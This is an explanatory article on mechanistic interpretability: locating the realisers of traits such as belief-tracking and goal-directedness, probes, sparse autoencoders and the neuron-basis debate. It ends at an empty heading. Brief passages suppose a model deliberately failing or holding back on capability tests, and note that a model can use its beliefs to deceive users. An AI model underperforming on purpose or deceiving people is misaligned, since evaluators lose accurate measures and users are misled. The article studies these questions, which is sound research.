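# Locating the internal mechanisms behind functionally defined traits in language models

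## Functional roles, realisers and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Its developers use an automatic process to adjust the network's billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, rather than writing the prediction procedure themselves. They can learn very little from the training method about how the finished network arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at what goes into the model and what comes out.

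Many of the traits that researchers hope to find inside a model are defined by what they do, without mention of any part of the model. Examples are "keeps track of what the user believes" and "has the goal of winning the game". To locate such a trait, researchers need to state its functional role and then search for its realiser, which is whatever in the model performs that role. Philosophers of mind drew this distinction in the 1960s for pains and beliefs in brains, and their vocabulary carries over well to language models.

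### The job and what does it

In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Setting the right combination typically causes the lock to be unlocked, and an unlocked lock typically opens when gently pulled. Someone who knows this knows what "unlocked" means. Taking the lock apart shows that it contains a row of slotted discs, and that the right combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. For locks of this build, being unlocked is therefore having the slots lined up. Lewis adds the words "for these locks" to the conclusion. The restriction matters because an electronic lock can be unlocked even though it has no discs.

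A trait's functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that defines it, whatever carries out that pattern. The realiser is the component or set of components that plays the role in a particular system. For example, in one kind of lock, the realiser of "unlocked" is a set of lined-up slots.

Roughly, an internal state of a chat model plays the role "keeps track of what the user believes" if the user's statements and hints produce it, it changes when the user changes her mind, and it affects what the model writes next, for instance by leading the model to correct a mistake or agree with it. The state must also stay distinct from the model's own information about the subject, since users are sometimes wrong. A testable specification needs much more, but this sketch shows that the role does not specify where in the model the state is.

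Lewis proposed that mental states in general work like the lock. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, set the reasoning out in three steps:

- By definition, mental state M is whatever occupies causal role R.
- Physiologists discover that neural state N occupies R.
- Therefore M is N.

The identification follows logically from the two premises, so it doesn't have to be added for the sake of a simpler theory. Lewis used a detective story to show where the definition of R comes from. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what the detective says. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, they have to conclude that X, Y and Z are those three.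 In symbols, the theory is T[t], where t stands for the new names. Replacing the names with variables gives T[x], and the definition is t = ιx T[x], which reads "t is the one and only x of which T is true". For mental states, T consists of the commonplaces that everybody accepts about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions cause one another.

Lewis defined a state by its typical causes and effects, so it can be present on an occasion when its usual effects are missing, as when a paralysed person is in pain and cannot show it. Similarly, a model could register a user's mistaken belief and produce text that gives no sign of it, which is one reason to examine the model's internals. Lewis also allowed for small errors in the theory. If nothing fits the story exactly, the names refer to whatever fits best, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. Real network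 components seldom fit a description perfectly, so applying the definition to them will often depend on this allowance. The definition also requires a single occupant. If the detective's story turned out to be true of Green, White and Scarlet as well, Lewis was inclined to say that X, Y and Z named nobody.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a word like "pain" names a role or the thing that fills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls the two camps role functionalists and realizer functionalists. For research on language models, it is simplest to use a trait's name for the role. Two models can then share a trait, such as keeping track of the user's beliefs, even if they do it by different means.

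### Same role, different realisers

*Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) defines multiple realisability as the actual or possible realisation of one cognitive kind by more than one "relevantly different" physical realiser. Humans have memories because of the hippocampus, while bees have them because of quite different structures, the mushroom bodies. The standard contrast is water, all of which is H2O. Claims about actual and possible realisation need different evidence. A thought experiment about silicon Martians can support a claim about what could play a role, but only an examination of real systems can show that the realisers in fact differ.

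Realisers count as "relevantly different" when their mechanisms differ. Polger's example is a set of ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see to some extent, which looked like vision with a new realiser. Sceptics replied that they saw much worse than normal ferrets and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so it was unclear whether the function was the same or the mechanism was different. In language models, too, it is easy to mistake superficial differences for different realisers. Two models that start training from different random numbers will end up with different weights almost everywhere, and the part that does a given job may sit in layer 10 of one and layer 14 of the other. Those differences alone don't show that the two models do the job by different mechanisms.

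Heterogeneity can turn up in three places, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

Realisers may differ between models, which is the case most like that of humans and bees. Lewis's account easily accommodates this. In a footnote to his 1972 paper, he allowed that the occupant of a role might vary between species or even between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports his comparison with a lottery, where "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless they refer to different weeks. Likewise, user-belief tracking may have different realisers in different models.

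A trait's realisers may also differ between tasks in a single model. A model might follow a user's beliefs through one set of components when it answers quiz questions and through another when it edits an essay. A claim about the trait's realisers then has to be qualified by task as well as by model, because identifying the components used for quiz questions does not establish which ones are used for essays.

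The hardest case is a single model that does the same thing in several ways at once. The philosopher Terence Horgan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised this possibility for one human brain at a single moment. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that language models run crude mechanisms, such as memorised phrases and word-sequence statistics, alongside more sophisticated and general ones. Such a model does not meet Lewis's requirement that a role have a single occupant, so there may be no single realiser for a researcher to find.

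*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports experiments in which several different subsets of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and the same algorithm could match different parts of its activations. These results may partly reflect true redundancy, with two mechanisms both at work, and partly ambiguity in the method, with one mechanism that fits several descriptions. When two candidates pass the same test, that result alone does not show which explanation applies.

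### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. Suppose a user types "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital is". The correct continuation is "Canberra", but the user has suggested "Sydney".

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. If each word and the full stop make one token, there are twelve. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and includes information about the token's position. Context plays no part at this stage, so "capital" gets the same starting vector here as it would in a sentence about investment.

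Each position now has its own running vector, the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer reads from it and adds something to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which the technical literature usually abbreviates as MLP. Barez and colleagues write the update as

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Interpretability researchers often use this fact to ask what a single part contributed.

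Only attention moves information from one position to another. It uses many attention heads running in parallel. At the last position, the word "is", a head computes a short vector called the query. It compares the query with another short vector, the key, at that position and every earlier one, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then uses those proportions to take a weighted average of a third vector, the value, across the same positions. After one more multiplication, it adds the result to the stream at "is". One head might draw mostly on "Australia" and bring over the information that the question concerns that country, while another might draw mostly on "Sydney".

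The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (the original design sets negative values to zero), and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Feed-forward layers often retrieve facts. For example, when "capital" and "Australia" are both present in the stream, a feed-forward layer could add a vector that favours "Canberra".

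After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "Canberra" scores 14 and "Sydney" 12, then "Canberra" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If the head that copied "Sydney" had added three more points to the logit for "Sydney", that token would have scored 15 and the model would most likely have repeated the user's mistake. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

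This trace is schematic, and a real model spreads each step over many heads and layers, but it does show two kinds of storage. The model stores the fact that Canberra is the capital in its weights, along with the ability to track users' beliefs, both acquired in training. It represents this user's contrary belief only in the activations for this prompt. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a corresponding distinction between dispositional attitudes, which a system holds even when they are idle, and occurrent ones, which are active at a given time.

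### What can count as a component

A realiser could be any of the parts just described. A single neuron is the smallest candidate and the easiest to examine, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. An attention head is a natural candidate when the role is to retrieve information from earlier in the text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and heads, the parts the engineers built, often don't match the roles that researchers care about.

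So researchers also look for directions. An activation vector with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space gives each number a fixed weight. The weighted sum measures how far the point lies along the direction. The leading hypothesis is that models store many concepts as directions, and fit in more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

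A single direction represents one quantity, such as degree of confidence. To find how a model represents something more complex, such as which of several cities a user has in mind, researchers look for a subspace, a small set of directions that they can read or edit separately from the rest. A circuit is larger still and consists of a set of components and the connections through which they pass information. A realiser can also be spread over so many heads, neurons and layers that no short list captures it.

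The choice among these depends partly on the purpose. Williams and colleagues argue against the idea that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists, similarly, may explain the same event in terms of organs or cells. A successful explanation at one level can also miss what matters at another. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction they can use to increase or decrease refusal, but other structures that matter for it may have gone unnoticed.

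### Whether a realiser amounts to a belief

Even if a search finds a subspace that carries the user's opinion and affects the answer, this may not show that the model believes the user thinks Sydney is the capital. Functionalism, the view that a mental state's role makes it the state it is, can seem to imply that the model has this belief. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the strong claim that an AI whose internal states are functionally identical to human beliefs and desires has beliefs and desires, but functional identity is a demanding condition. A human belief combines with other beliefs, desires, perception and plans of every sort, whereas the role in an interpretability experiment usually covers a few kinds of prompt and a few kinds of answer.

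Functionalists disagree about how much of the human role a state must play. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) observes, functionalism cannot be used to judge artificial systems until someone specifies the role. If the role requires only the right dispositions to behave and reason, some systems built on language models can count as having beliefs, but they may not if the role comes from the empirical psychology of humans. On the interpretationist view discussed in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpretationist therefore would not look for a realiser to decide whether a model has beliefs. Finding the subspace would explain how the model does what it does, but whether it has beliefs would still depend on the predictions.

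Research can continue without an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recommends describing what models can do in functional terms and warns against taking fluent text as evidence of beliefs or desires. Chalmers suggests a wider category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which does not presuppose a mind. A thermostat qualifies because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. The category is useful because it requires so little, but this also means that membership shows little about minds. A subspace that tracks a user's opinion can qualify while falling far short of what people ordinarily mean by a belief.

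## Writing a testable specification of the trait

"Keeps track of what the user believes" is too loose to test. An experimenter who has found a promising subspace needs to know what would count against it. A usable specification therefore lists the changes to a prompt that should alter the state, the changes that should leave it alone, and the effects that the state should have on the output. For the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the list might look like this:

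| Condition | What the experimenter compares or does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The state follows the user's statements | "I think the capital is Sydney" and "I think the capital is Melbourne" | The state differs |
| It follows hints | The user asks which Sydney bus stops at the federal parliament | The same state as after an open statement |
| It updates | The user adds "I've just looked it up, it's Canberra" | The state changes to Canberra |
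| It ignores mere mentions | "I was born in Sydney" | No change |
| It concerns this user's beliefs only | "My brother thinks it's Sydney", or "Suppose Sydney were the capital" | No change |
| It can differ from the model's own answer | "What is the capital?" and "What do I think the capital is?" | Canberra, then Sydney |
| It alters the reply | The experimenter edits the state from Sydney to Melbourne and leaves the prompt alone | The model corrects a belief about Melbourne and still gives Canberra as the capital |

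Each row excludes a rival explanation. If the experimenter never tried "I was born in Sydney", a state that only represented the word "Sydney" would pass the test. The comparison with the model's own answer matters most when the user is wrong, because when the user is right, the model's information about the world and about the user agree, and no test can distinguish the two.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fifteen models could recognize a user's stated belief regardless of whether it was true. The prompts took the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. The models answered correctly for 92.1% of true statements but only 54.4% of false ones. When a user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether the user believed this. The models did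 better, at 80.7%, when the believer was "James" or "Mary". These scores are out of date because the models are from 2024, but the gap between the user and named third parties is a reason not to assume that a result about characters in a story also holds for the user.

### Attitudes to propositions

The rows about the brother and the supposition reflect a distinction central to what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability. This means explaining a system through its attitudes, such as belief, desire or degree of confidence, to propositions, which are what whole sentences express. It requires more than a list of active concepts, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires more than identifying the proposition, since a system may believe that lenders often refuse loans to some group, or it may have that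 outcome as a goal. In the Sydney case, finding that "Sydney" and "capital" are both active doesn't show whether the model represents a fact, a supposition or somebody's belief.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Current methods fall well short of this, since most work only for belief-like attitudes and many need researchers to choose the propositions in advance.

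He also sorts the conditions for representing something into two kinds. Information conditions concern what causes a state. For example, a state carries information about edges if it reliably occurs when edges are present. Use conditions concern the state's effects. Most of the table is about information, and the last row is about use. Philosophers widely hold that neither kind is enough by itself.

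### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) specify what would count as a model's own beliefs about the world. They want to know whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine its output. Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

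Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers read from the state are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they could hardly help explain why the model performs well. This is hard to test because a test set has to consist of settled facts, and on settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which shows that the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

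To be coherent, a set of beliefs must be roughly consistent and must not change when a claim is reworded. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and the same method should work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence alone can't identify belief, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can pass the same checks.

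Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers but not about cities would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because they want to read beliefs on subjects where researchers don't know the answers. They also report some evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Anyone asking whether a trait has one realiser or several should test uniformity separately, because including it in the specification would exclude heterogeneous realisers by definition.

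The last condition, use, requires the model to draw on the state as a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Grammar is easier to test this way, because an edit that turns "People" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect on the output, because a model can use true beliefs to inform its user or to deceive them, and the resulting text is very different.

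These conditions apply to the user's beliefs, except that an accurate state must match what the user thinks, even when the user is wrong. The answer key therefore comes from the user's statements rather than an encyclopedia.

### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

A specification can also describe a pattern in behaviour that researchers can check before they look inside the model. If a model has a degree of belief about a question, a single number should predict how it responds to many prompts about that question. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The questions were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They gave the model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases per question. Three prompts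 asked for a probability judgement, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

For each yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0.

Here z is the inferred degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)). The two constants determine how much belief the decision requires and how sharply the choice depends on it. The simple form matters because a sufficiently flexible function could encode any set of answers in one number, whereas in this one more belief can only make "yes" more likely.

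Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate in subjects and types of decision left out of the fitting. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Asking the best models directly for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of z.

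A bet at 2:1, an instruction to act above a probability of one third, and a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm should all lead to the same choice. Weaker models were less consistent across these framings, and often needed more confidence when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then repeatedly asked each for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the question. A specification that refers to "the model's belief" therefore has to state whether it means the belief of the trained weights or of one run.

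All of this concerns single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. It also doesn't identify which mechanism or mechanisms produce the trait, since sixteen answers can agree whether they came from one mechanism or several.

### Goals, and the ability to reach them

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses prediction to define goal-directedness. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues that goal. The paper expresses the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

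Their example is a mouse with cheese placed randomly to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The researchers consider a family of imaginary mice, each of which picks a direction with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). With β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. The best match for the real mouse is β = log 2, which gives exactly 80%. The average log-probability of the real mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin toss it would be log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

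A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure counts any strong dependence on the utility function. The result also depends on the choice of outcomes. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would mean little. A spurious goal can also predict behaviour well until circumstances change.

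A score of 0.19 might mean that the mouse has little interest in cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring performance relative to capability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's capabilities − random result).

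The mouse's average result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and random movement gives 0. If its sense of smell is correct only 80% of the time, 0.6 is the best it could do, so it scores 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, the best possible result is 1, so it scores 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to models that built towers from blocks of unknown height. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, with a random error of around 10% each time. To estimate capability, the researchers had each model judge the heights of single blocks, recorded its errors, and simulated the tower it would build if it made only those errors. Most of the eight models, all available in early 2025, performed below their estimated capability on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure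 each block several times, but it measured each only once before proceeding. Encouragement in the prompt helped somewhat.

The method assumes that a model's performance on small tasks shows what it can do. A model that also held back on the single-block tasks would appear less capable rather than less motivated. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a trained preference for short answers would lower it.

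### Behaviour or internals first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that searching for internal states that match a list of features is too fragile unless researchers also observe behaviour across many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, where accepting means treating the claim as settled for the purpose of acting. A builder may believe a ladder is sound but still treat it as unsafe because a fall would be serious. Like beliefs, acceptances guide output, are fairly coherent and occur across subjects, so a state could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what is at stake while keeping the evidence fixed, which should shift acceptance but not belief. Friedman and Duede ask for "severe"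 tests like this one, which a system without the trait would almost certainly fail.

They accept internal methods but want behaviour to guide their use. They cite research on electric fish, in which scientists first studied responses to signals that covered the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When the scientists applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

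Behaviour does not always reveal a system's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study of a model that navigates a grid, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may fail consistently because it lacks an ability rather than the goal. A system with a different goal may also behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves its goal. Everitt and colleagues' formula accounts for a lack of ability only if the small tasks measure ability correctly, and it does not account for deliberate failure.

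Friedman and Duede's objection is the easier one to answer, because experimenters can add prompts that vary the stakes and the evidence. But adding prompts won't distinguish between two internal arrangements that produce the same behaviour on all of them. It therefore makes sense to use behaviour to write the specification, then intervene on the internals to find out what meets it. Smolin and Wilder likewise see behavioural work as a way to state precisely what a search for mechanisms should explain.

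### Building the test prompts

Most tests of a specification use matched pairs, two prompts that are alike except for one property. If the activations or the answers differ, that property is the likely reason. Suzgun and colleagues wrote 500 true statements and a false version of each, for instance by replacing Emi Koussi with Mount Kilimanjaro as the highest point in the Sahara. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their grids, which changed the layout but not the difficulty.

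The correct answer should also vary across the set. In Suzgun and colleagues' questions about who believes what, "yes" is always an acceptable answer, so a model that always said yes would get full marks. These questions can reveal a failure, but a high score is little evidence of the trait. A better set could always ask "Which city do I think is the capital?", with two competing cities as answers, and vary both their order and who holds which belief.

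| Text before the question | Correct answer | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| I think it's Sydney. Ravi thinks it's Melbourne. | Sydney | First |
| I think it's Melbourne. Ravi thinks it's Sydney. | Melbourne | First |
| Ravi thinks it's Melbourne. I think it's Sydney. | Sydney | Last |
| Ravi thinks it's Sydney. I think it's Melbourne. | Melbourne | Last |

A model gets half of these right if it copies the most recent city, copies the first city, or always says "Sydney". A model that ignores the user and answers "Canberra" gets none right. Randomizing the order, names and cities across hundreds of prompts has the same effect.

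The model can still copy whichever city follows "I think". To block this shortcut, the text must never state the belief, so that the model has to infer it from what the person has seen. Psychologists already have tests of this kind. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that an animal could predict the behavior of someone with true beliefs just by attending to the facts, so a convincing test needs someone whose belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a test for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child has to point to where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds typically choose the chocolate's new location, while most children answer correctly by about age five. In the best-known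 version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a doll named Sally leaves a marble in a basket and another named Anne moves it to a box.

The story can be turned into a matched pair in which Anne moves the marble either "while Sally is away" or "while Sally watches". The containers appear in the same order in both versions, but the correct answer changes from the basket to the box. Swapping the containers in half of the stories prevents a model from scoring better by preferring one word. New characters and objects are better than the originals, which models may have memorised from their training data. Suzgun and colleagues left out the Sally-Anne test for this reason.

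*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failure counts against an ability only when no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. This is a reply to critics who cite failures on slightly reworded stories as evidence that models cannot reason about beliefs at all. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters. The 1985 experimenters asked where Sally would look, but also where the marble was at the start and where it was now, and these two extra questions are a useful check for models too. A model that answers both correctly but is wrong about where Sally will look has followed the story and missed her belief. If it gets all three wrong, it may have lost track of the marble.

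## Reading a trait from activations

Once researchers have a specification and a set of matched prompts, they first look for where information about the trait is present inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to search. Researchers can take a network apart and work out what each component does, or they can start from a concept and look for components that correspond to it. Researchers who define a trait by its functional role already have the concept, and usually begin with a probe.

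### How a probe works

To build a probe for the user's belief about Australia's capital, an experimenter runs hundreds of prompts through the model. Half come from users who think the capital is Sydney and half from users who think it is Melbourne. The experimenter saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, for instance the last token, so each prompt yields a vector h and a label. A linear probe converts the vector into a probability:

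Pr(Sydney) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a direction, w · h measures how far h lies along it, and b sets the threshold. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the language model. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts and repeats the procedure at other layers and positions. If accuracy stays at chance up to layer 10 and is high from layer 14, the information probably reaches that position between those layers.

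A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

d = (mean of h for Sydney) − (mean of h for Melbourne).

The experimenter measures how far new activations lie along d and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. This difference-of-means direction works with few examples, but it includes everything that differs on average between the groups. If the Sydney prompts happened to be longer, d would partly measure length. A logistic probe can give less weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, although it may pick up a small accidental cue that separates the training prompts. Both methods assume that a single direction and threshold are enough.

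Whether that assumption holds can depend on how the experimenter describes the property. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined a small transformer that other researchers had trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc was right 74% of the time. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%. An experimenter who had tried only the first set of labels would have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

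A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, assumes much less about the form of the information. It scored 89% on black and white, but part of that score may come from the probe computing the colour from other information in the activations. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, but a small network can easily combine them.

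The same could happen with the Sally-Anne story. A model might represent where the marble started and whether Sally saw it move, but never combine the two into a representation of Sally's belief. A powerful probe could combine them itself and predict her belief with perfect accuracy. A strong enough probe could even work out her belief from the starting vectors of all the tokens. The activations can't contain more information about the answer than the text does, so a very powerful probe may only confirm that the text contains the answer.

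In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving words arbitrary labels and training the same probe on them. If the probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Another control is to train the probe on activations from a network with random weights, since probes can also reach high accuracy on those.

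### Neurons and learned features

A probe finds a direction for a property the experimenter chose in advance. Researchers also want units they can list and inspect without knowing what they are looking for. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (2026) still takes it as established that many neurons in language models respond to several distinct patterns. The usual explanation is superposition, in which concepts' directions overlap.

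Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and g usually sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy x̂ and penalises the use of many features at once. Each column of W_dec is a direction, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

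The copy is never exact, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that nobody can interpret the error term left over. Learned features are also subject to splitting, in which one concept turns into several narrower features, and absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a more specific one responds instead. For example, a feature for "the user is mistaken" might stay inactive whenever a feature for "the user is mistaken about geography" is active.

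### The case for neurons in late 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons as interpretable units. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including a 2023 OpenAI project that rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of "poles" have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative values of a neuron. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

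Part of Cammarata's explanation is that the early image model had architectural faults that made its late layers unusually messy. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The other part is that a neuron's triggers can seem unrelated to someone who hasn't seen how it developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In this account, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

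In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two triggers have little in common, but the vector the neuron adds corresponds to "John".

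To interpret such vectors, they used the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90%, which concerns a neuron's roles across many texts rather than on a single occasion.

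Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

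Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers on the related question of how many active neurons matter. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

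A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This is a good reason to test neurons along with other units when looking for a realiser, but not a reason to expect the realiser to consist of only a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Probes are still needed even when neurons are readable. In the second part of their work, neurons they chose without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less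 well than classifiers trained on labels.

### One mechanism that looks like many

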